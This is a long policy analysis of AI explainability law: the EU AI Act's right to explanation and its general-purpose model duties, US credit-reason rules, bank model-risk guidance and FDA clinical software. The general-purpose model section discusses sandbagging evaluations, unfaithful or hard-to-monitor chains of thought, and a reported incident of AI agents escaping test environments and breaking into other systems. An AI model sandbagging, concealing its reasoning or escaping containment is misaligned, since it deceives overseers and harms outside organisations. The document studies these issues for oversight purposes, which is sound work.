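According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), systems that reach the market before the relevant date generally have to meet the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterward. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Many AI tools change often, so providers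 and authorities will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The delay does not cover Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated Article 113, which applies the Act from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

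But Nadia cannot use it yet. Article 86 gives rights only against deployers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. The European Commission also said this in *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments about the proposed amendment. It explained that provisions such as Article 86 "may already apply" but have no practical effect because nobody is yet subject to them.

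The first usable requests under Article 86 should come after 2 December 2027. A lawyer for Nadia might argue that the article already applies, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and hiring tools are on that list today. That argument is weak, because the list takes effect through Article 6. It also conflicts with Article 111, which exempts "operators" of high-risk systems that reached the market before the 2027 date, unless those systems change significantly from that date on. Operators include deployers as well as providers, so on that wording the exemption also covers the duty to explain. An employer that keeps an old, unchanged tool may therefore never have to answer a request, unless it is a public authority.

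### Criticism from consumer groups and the missing guidance

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, campaigned for Article 86. It now warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without official guidelines the right could become "a purely formal obligation". Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply, no format and no procedure for refusing a request, which supports this concern.

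BEUC thinks an explanation should disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how those data led to the result. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. It also wants to link Article 86 to Article 85, which lets people complain to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. Nadia would get her explanation first and, if it suggested a breach of the Act, attach it to a complaint.

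BEUC argues that for that to work, the explanation must help people recognise breaches such as biased training data or missing human oversight. This would require more of deployers than the article clearly requires. Nadia's employer can describe its own oversight, but it did not train the tool and may know nothing about the data beyond what is in the provider's instructions. An authority could demand the provider's documentation and would be better placed to judge it. BEUC is more convincing when it asks for deadlines and for reasons when a request is refused, since an honest deployer could provide both with little effort.

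Enforcement is another weak point. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching certain articles, including Article 26 but not Article 86, so penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation depend largely on national law. The 2026 amendment partly closes this gap by letting the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision. But it supervises deployers only when they belong to the same corporate group as the provider, so the amendment would not help Nadia if her employer had bought its tool from a provider outside its group.

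The industry has responded mainly with arguments about time and cost. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks approved of the postponement. Supporters of the delay argue that companies would otherwise have to build compliance systems before knowing what standards would require and authorities would expect, and might then have to rebuild them. Lawmakers accepted this argument, although the Commission had reminded governments in December 2025 that standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. The argument is stronger for a provider's technical documentation than for Article 86, because an employer does not need a European standard to tell Nadia that it used a cut-off of 70.

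Official guidance might settle some of these questions. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the duties on documentation, instructions, oversight and deployers, but it appears not to have done so yet. The Commission has adopted *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but these concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Its guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft in August, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Some national authorities have moved sooner. For example, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its *Technical documentation guideline* (2025). The Commission's mandate for guidelines on high-risk duties does not mention Article 86, so the Commission could complete them without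 answering BEUC's questions about what Nadia should receive.

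## What the EU AI Act requires of the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Nadia's hiring tool is a system, but if it runs on a large language model, that model is a general-purpose model, and a different company may have trained it. The duties on providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and lawmakers kept that date when they postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

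### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers nearly every provider of a general-purpose model. They must write technical documentation that the AI Office can request, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, which describe the network's layout and size but not what it has learned.

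Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. A systemic risk is specific to such advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

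Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) uses these duties as one basis for its testing scheme. Article 55(1) does not mention explainability, interpretability or model internals.

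### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Because Article 55 is brief, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice that spells out one way to comply. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, and they warn that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

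The Code is voluntary. The official edition, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance and adds that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet every obligation in Article 55 but has to show compliance in some other way. Christoph notes that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

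### What the chapter requires, permits and merely suggests

The chapter's wording separates commitments from suggestions fairly consistently. "Signatories will" introduces a commitment, while "examples are" and "such as" introduce options. These are the clauses that bear on explaining a model or looking inside it:

| Clause | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluating the model with state-of-the-art methods | Required, but interpretability is not among the examples of methods |
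| Appendix 3.2 | Minimising the risk that the model deceives its evaluators | Required, with a free choice of technique |
| Appendix 3.4 | Giving evaluators activations, gradients and other technical details | Required where "appropriate" |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability as a possible source of risk | The provider must consider it when identifying risks |
| Measure 3.5 | Giving outside evaluators chains of thought after release | Required if they are available, except for models similar to ones already judged safe |
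| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought | Example |
| Measure 5.1 | Making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent | Example |
| Measure 7.5 | Telling the AI Office that chains of thought have become harder to read | Example of a change that a provider may have to report |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Using reasoning traces to support an evaluation's results | Example |

Measure 3.2 lists question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. It also lists "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw they want to study, as Hubinger and colleagues did in their insecure-code experiment. Researchers can study such models by testing their behaviour or examining their internals. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider may use interpretability methods and cite the results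 when it argues that a model's risks are acceptable. It can omit them without breaching the measure if its other methods meet the required standard.

Appendix 3.4 deals most directly with model internals. It requires that evaluation teams get "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores used to select a language model's next piece of text). Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators, whom a signatory must normally involve. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, but "as appropriate" limits that minimum to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Adequate access may therefore not always cover activations.

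The appendix requires providers to give evaluators the access their method needs, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a method that needs access to the model's internals. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new model could help attackers break into a power company's network. The provider has to give its evaluators the model's activations if they plan to run a classifier on them, but not if they plan only to test the model on a hundred hacking tasks and count the successes.

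Appendix 1.3.3 lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among potential sources of systemic risk, alongside poor security and access to tools. Signatories must consider these sources when they decide which risks a model poses, but they can respond to a risk without making the model less opaque. For example, a provider could conclude that its model's opacity makes loss of control more likely, and respond with closer monitoring or restricted access.

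### Chains of thought

The chapter discusses chains of thought in more places than it discusses activations. A chain of thought is text the model writes before its answer, so reading it is not an examination of the model's internals, but it may reveal plans that the answer leaves out. In the power-company test, for example, a model might write that it should fail some tasks to avoid attracting attention.

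Two of the clauses have practical effects. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, including any chains of thought. It does not mention activations. Measure 7.5 requires signatories to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks or how well safeguards work, and gives a less legible chain of thought as an example. A provider whose next model reasons in unreadable shorthand would have good reason to report it, though the measure does not prohibit releasing such a model.

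The chapter mentions a model's "inner workings" only in its glossary, where one listed way to support the accuracy of an evaluation is to use reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that are "representative" of those workings. The second condition matters because a readable trace can still be unfaithful. The drafters knew this, since Measure 5.1 mentions that a provider might filter its training data to prevent "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". They did not specify how an evaluator should establish that a trace is representative. An evaluator could compare the trace with the model's activations, or change the prompt and see whether the stated reasons change accordingly.

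The evidence that reaches the AI Office is mostly behavioural too. Before release, a signatory sends the Office a Model Report with the results of relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and a description of the evaluators' access. The Office can therefore learn that a provider withheld activations from evaluators, but the report need not include any analysis of activations.

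### Could "state of the art" come to require interpretability?

The chapter repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as the best methods at a given time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. Providers therefore cannot keep the standard low by all using the same old tests, and the standard rises as research advances, even if nobody amends the text.

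The argument applies most clearly to deception. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Suppose the model in the power-company test solves 20 of the hundred tasks. The provider then gives it a little further training on similar tasks, a technique the appendix suggests, and it solves 60. The model may have been hiding its ability, or it may have learned from the training. If researchers developed a classifier that read a model's activations and reliably distinguished the two cases, it would be at the forefront of research on the problem the appendix describes. A signatory that ignored it would struggle to argue that it had minimised the risk.

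Other clauses support this reading. According to the chapter's preamble, appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Measure 7.6 lists a material improvement in evaluation methods as a possible reason to update a Model Report, if the improvement undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory that relies on a particular method to be able to justify its choice if the AI Office asks. Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art, so a version of the argument also applies to Meta.

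There are several obstacles to requiring interpretability work under the Act. Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols and tools", and interpretability has few of either. The Code's preamble also welcomes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so a provider could defend a more efficient behavioural test that worked as well. EU law also requires any demand from a regulator to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have no established method for deciding when it is proportionate to require an evaluation. The AI Office would be in a weak legal position if it insisted on months of work with an unproven technique.

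*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that current practice is far from such a requirement. It proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and matches each to a term in the Code. Black-box access (querying the model and reading its outputs) corresponds to best practice. Partial, or grey-box, access corresponds to the state of the art. Full white-box access to internals corresponds to the "more innovative" methods that the Code mentions but does not generally require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly found that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive access to model internals.

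This evidence is less decisive for a provider's own tests. A company already has its model's weights and activations, so the access it gives outsiders is little guide to what its staff could do. The obstacle for internal evaluations is that the methods may not work on flaws that nobody planted. The insecure-code experiment did not test this.

The text could therefore come to require interpretability without amendment, but probably only for particular questions. This would most likely happen if a published method caught sandbagging that behavioural tests miss, and a large developer could easily afford to use it. Even then, a provider would only have to run that test, and could pass it while understanding little about how its model works. The drafters recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, and that the AI Office issue guidance in between,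 so an official statement might settle the point before a court has to.

### The AI Office's power to look inside

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it may do this when a provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access through an API, which lets software query the model, or by other technical means, "including source code". The Office must give reasons for its request and set a deadline.

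The article does not mention weights or activations, but under the European Commission's rules for applying it, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "access to inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. If "system state" covers activations, as it plausibly does, the AI Office's experts could change an internal value and observe how the output changes, which is the basic experiment of mechanistic interpretability. They could also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider could not see what they were testing.

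This is the strongest provision on internals in the AI Act's rules for these models, but it gives the AI Office a power and does not impose a standing duty on providers to study their models. The office would need staff who can interpret a model's weights. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 staff worked on AI safety, whereas the Code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

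### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It prefers to start with informal discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those fail, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under those powers, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the market.

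OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model before the powers began, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos after August "if needed".

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators. The answers should show how companies have interpreted "as appropriate" in Appendix 3.4.

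Later requests concerned incidents from the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked both companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations.

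The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. In early December its spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story in which unnamed sources said formal proceedings could open in December or January.

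Any such case would involve a dispute over the Act's scope. The Act exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape during testing. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but this voluntary promise cannot extend the Act's scope. The question matters for interpretability because developers would learn most from examining a model's internals before they release it.

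### Risk reports and letters of explanation

Suppose the hiring tool used to assess Nadia runs on a frontier model from another company. Under Article 53, the model's developer must tell the tool's provider what the model can and cannot do. Under Article 55, the developer must assess whether the model could help with a biological attack or escape human control, and as a signatory to the Code of Practice, it reports the results to the AI Office. Neither duty entitles Nadia to anything, and her right to an explanation is against her employer.

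The two sets of duties therefore encourage different research. An employer or tool provider needs a short, accurate account of one decision, and can usually get it from inputs and outputs. The provider of a frontier model has to show that dangerous behaviour is unlikely, including behaviour that the model might conceal during tests. Article 55 does not contain the word "explanation", but it gives a provider more reason to study a model's internals than any duty to explain a decision does, because outputs are least reliable as evidence of concealed behaviour.

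## Credit and banking rules

Since the 1970s, long before the GDPR or the AI Act, US law has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, including when the decision is automated. Bank supervisors separately expect banks to check that their models work, which is called *model risk management*. The duty to give reasons protects applicants, while model risk management mainly protects the bank and its depositors. A lender can meet one requirement and fail the other, for instance if its model predicts defaults well but its refusal letters cite the wrong factors.

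### What a US lender owes a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to the reasons for an *adverse action*, such as a refusal or a cut in a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the act, normally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

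Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons for denying credit, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Scoring companies give each reason a short code, known in the industry as a *reason code*, which the lender's software turns into a line in the letter to the applicant.

Judith, the applicant with the F rating, would get a different explanation in the US than in the EU. The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, so an EU lender might tell her that a C would have got her the loan. If the rating is the lender's own score, that explanation alone would fail Regulation B, because it leaves out why she got an F. A US lender would have to name the cause, such as her payment history. But it would not have to tell her what would change the result, since the commentary does not require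 lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

In a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up, a lender can find the principal reasons by subtraction. The commentary accepts several methods. The lender may compare the applicant's points with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 280 and Judith scores 185:

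| Factor | Judith | Average of those who just passed | Judith's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Judith's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 110 | 70 | 75 | 35 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 90 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Length of employment | 35 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Age of accounts | 50 | 40 | none | 45 | none |
| Total | 185 | 285 | | 265 | |

Her main problem is her payment history on the first comparison and her debts on the second. So the principal reason depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses, even when anyone can read the formula. A neural network adds another difficulty because it doesn't assign separate points to each factor. Lenders therefore use feature attribution to estimate each factor's share, then match the most damaging factors to reason codes.

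### The CFPB's two circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars, which are published statements of how it reads the law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) makes no exception for lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. A lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons was not allowed to use the algorithm for credit decisions. The CFPB also noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that used them had to be able to validate the approximation, which came close to a legal test of faithfulness.

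In the 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against just choosing the closest reason on the sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not comply. A lender that cut a customer's limit because of where he shopped would also have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

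The withdrawal did not amend ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons, and applicants can still sue for them. The main conclusion of 2022 follows closely from the regulation, because a lender that does not know its principal reasons cannot state them. The commentary requires lenders to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant might not see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. The withdrawal matters more for how specific a reason must be, because a lender can now argue more easily that the closest checkbox on an official form is specific enough.

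The requirement that lenders give the "actual" reasons for denying credit is an older and arguably firmer demand for faithful explanations than anything in the AI Act. It does not require a lender to look inside its model, since rerunning a rejected application with lower debts would show whether the applicant's debts were a real reason for the denial.

### Supervisory guidance in the US, the UK and Canada

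US examiners worked from a 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7, until the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces the new text, which keeps the main ideas but puts less pressure on banks. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. The agencies can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

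The agencies also withdrew older documents that dealt more directly with lending and explanations. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinds the office's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition of that booklet called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2 contains no such requirement. Practice may change more slowly than the guidance, because banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

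The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles, SS1/23, in 2023. Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has finished a broader text, *Guideline E-23*, which refers to explainability at nearly every stage of a model's life.

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Since April 2026, mainly to the largest banks | Since May 2024, to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital | From 1 May 2027, to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
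| Explainability | One optional way to assess a model's design | Poor explainability adds to a model's complexity, and so to its risk rating | The institution decides how much each model needs, and reviewers assess whether it has it |
| Models from suppliers | The bank should understand, validate and monitor them | The bank remains responsible for meeting the principles | The same expectations apply as for the institution's own models |

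Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the risk ratings make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because a bank must examine riskier models more closely and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier.

### One credit model in validation

Suppose a large US bank builds a neural network to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within two years. Its developers trained the network on 200,000 loans made between 2019 and 2023, and they want the bank to refuse anyone with an estimate above 8%. *Validation* is the check the bank normally carries out before first using the model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring.

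To assess conceptual soundness, validators ask whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose. They would notice, for example, that the developers had repayment data only for people who received loans, so the network never learned how refused applicants would have behaved. Validators could read a scorecard's points to confirm that late payments count against an applicant, but they can't read a neural network this way. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

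The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", but a bank would probably use feature attribution at this stage of validation. A 2024 survey by UK regulators, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that feature importance and SHAP were the explanation methods financial firms used most. Suppose the validators run such a method on 10,000 applications and find that the network strongly favours people who applied at a branch. They trace this to a 2021 promotion, when branches lent mainly to existing mortgage customers, who rarely default. The pattern holds in the old data but will mislead the bank about new customers who apply at a branch. Accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem if the test loans came from the same promotion.

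The validators would also compare the network with a simpler model trained on the same loans. If the two perform almost equally well, the developers have to explain why the bank needs the more complex one.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. The validators might test the network on 5,000 later loans that the developers had not used. If the network predicted an average default rate of 4%, or 200 defaults, and 310 borrowers defaulted, it understates the risk, even if its explanations look sensible. The validators can discover this without an explanation, although one may help them find the cause.

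After launch, the bank repeats such comparisons and sets limits that trigger a review. The results are delayed because the bank must wait up to two years to learn whether a borrower defaults. Attribution can provide an earlier warning. If irregular income accounts for 5% of refusals in January and 20% in June, the bank may be attracting a new kind of applicant, such as delivery workers, who were rare in the network's training data.

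Throughout this process, US supervisors expect *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force changes. Whoever discovers the branch problem must be able to delay the launch. A lending manager can also contribute, but only if she can see that branch applications raise the score and ask why. The US agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about which part of the organisation the reviewers work in. OSFI expects the review to be independent of the development team.

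A bank could follow the rules on model risk and still send inaccurate refusal letters. Those rules mostly address the bank's own exposure, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that they did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. The tool that selects reason codes deserves separate validation, because it can misidentify the reasons for a refusal even when the credit model is accurate.

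### Whether strict rules exclude better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that some models would fail a strict explainability requirement even though they would serve banks and customers better. They cite an example from Dutch regulators, in which banks that use their own models to calculate capital must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". A machine-learning model can find a pattern that seems counterintuitive and still estimate credit risk more accurately.

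Their first, modest remedy would require developers to justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They also propose a waiver for models that fall somewhat short of the explainability standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, keep people in charge of it, install automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions and be ready to stop using it quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use to certain kinds of loans or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

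The financial case for such a waiver can be strong even if the gain in accuracy is small. If a bank makes 100,000 loans and avoids defaults on an additional 0.5% of them, it avoids 500 defaults. At a loss of $10,000 each, that saves $5 million. However, the paper cites a Canadian report that found complex models do not always predict better, and the difference in accuracy was small in the home-equity data of Davis and colleagues.

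A bank needs some understanding of a model to know whether its better performance is real. The network in the example above might have looked clearly better in testing because it exploited the branch promotion. A supervisor who waived the explanation because of those results would have removed the check that showed they were misleading. Testing in varied scenarios, as the paper proposes, would reduce this risk only if someone thought to include a scenario without the promotion.

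A bank could reasonably apply the waiver to a model that flags card payments for a fraud team to review. But US supervisors could not apply it to the reasons for refusing a loan, because ECOA entitles the applicant to those reasons no matter how accurate the model is.

### Language models from outside suppliers

Few banks have the money or computing power to train a large language model, so most buy access to one. The supplier usually keeps the weights, may disclose little about the training data and can update the model at any time. In the 2024 UK survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same credit application can produce different answers. A bank that wants to test whether a factor mattered may have to run each version of the application many times.

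Supervisors took different positions on suppliers' models before banks began to use language models widely. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2011 US guidance allowed a bank to rely more on benchmarking and on *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how outputs respond to changes in inputs. Japan's regulator accepts validation that uses the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it, a rule that would exclude every large language model if applied literally.

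In the letter that accompanies *Guideline E-23*, Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, said it had made no exceptions for black-box models or for suppliers that would not share documentation, both of which institutions had asked about during the consultation. It also said that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm, so the guideline covers generative AI. OSFI declined to add a grace period for validating suppliers' updates, although institutions may allow limited uses before validation is complete. But when institutions said that proprietary techniques made validation difficult, OSFI answered that they should have "controls to assess whether the vendor solution is producing an appropriate response". A bank can meet that expectation by testing outputs. Under the guideline, a bank can also approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them.

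The US agencies left generative AI out of SR 26-2 because they considered it new and changing quickly, and told banks to rely on their own governance. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that this left bankers to work out the hardest questions themselves. In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which covers credit decisions among other uses. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term the office uses following a recent executive order.

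The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new duties for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors that a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use, along with the model's autonomy and whether anyone can reverse its decisions. A bank may also adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its checks if it depends on a supplier's model that changes continuously.

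*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that routine bank examinations now include questions about AI governance, the risks of relying on suppliers, and "kill switches" for turning a system off. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a separate list of questions, documents and risk tiers for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. A bank can answer questions about governance and kill switches without knowing how the model computes its outputs.

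Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that Anthropic's tracing research offers a glimpse into a language model, but they do not propose that banks or supervisors use the method. A bank could hardly apply it to a rented model, because the method requires access to the model's activations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that poor explainability may confine language models to low-risk work.

If a bank lets a language model refuse Judith credit, ECOA still requires the bank to give her the actual reasons. The bank could ask the model to write them, but its account might not reflect how it made the decision. A more cautious bank would use the model only to extract figures from her bank statements and leave the decision to a scorecard, whose points supply the reasons. If the model misread her income of $52,000 as $25,000, the refusal letter would cite insufficient income, and Judith would at least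 have grounds to question the figure.

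## Rules for clinical and medical-device AI

In the US, whether a regulator reviews medical software can depend on whether the software explains its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some that consist entirely of software. In 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from this regulation. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can check the basis of a recommendation.

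### The line between devices and exempt software

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
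4. Its developer intends the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

A good explanation can help software meet only the fourth criterion. The pneumonia network in the EDPS's example analyzes chest X-rays, so it is a device no matter how well its maker explains it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that replaced a 2022 version, explains how the agency currently interprets the criteria. It is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. For criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply even if the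 software is complex or involves trade secrets.

One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines. A doctor can open the guideline, compare it with her patient's results and see whether the tool applied it properly. A neural network trained on 50,000 patient records has no comparable document for her to check. Its developer can describe the records and report how often the network was right, and the FDA accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach. From this she can judge whether the tool suits patients like hers, but she can't retrace how it reached this recommendation. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient "will aid" her, but it doesn't make this a condition.

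The "basis" of a recommendation can therefore consist mostly of facts about data and testing. Criterion 4 also concerns whether the doctor can check that a recommendation is sound, which is different from knowing what produced it. If a language model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and agree with the advice, even if the guideline had no influence on the model's answer.

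The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. People in a hurry are more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, so software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 whatever its developer discloses. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, show how a small change can bring a tool back under full oversight:

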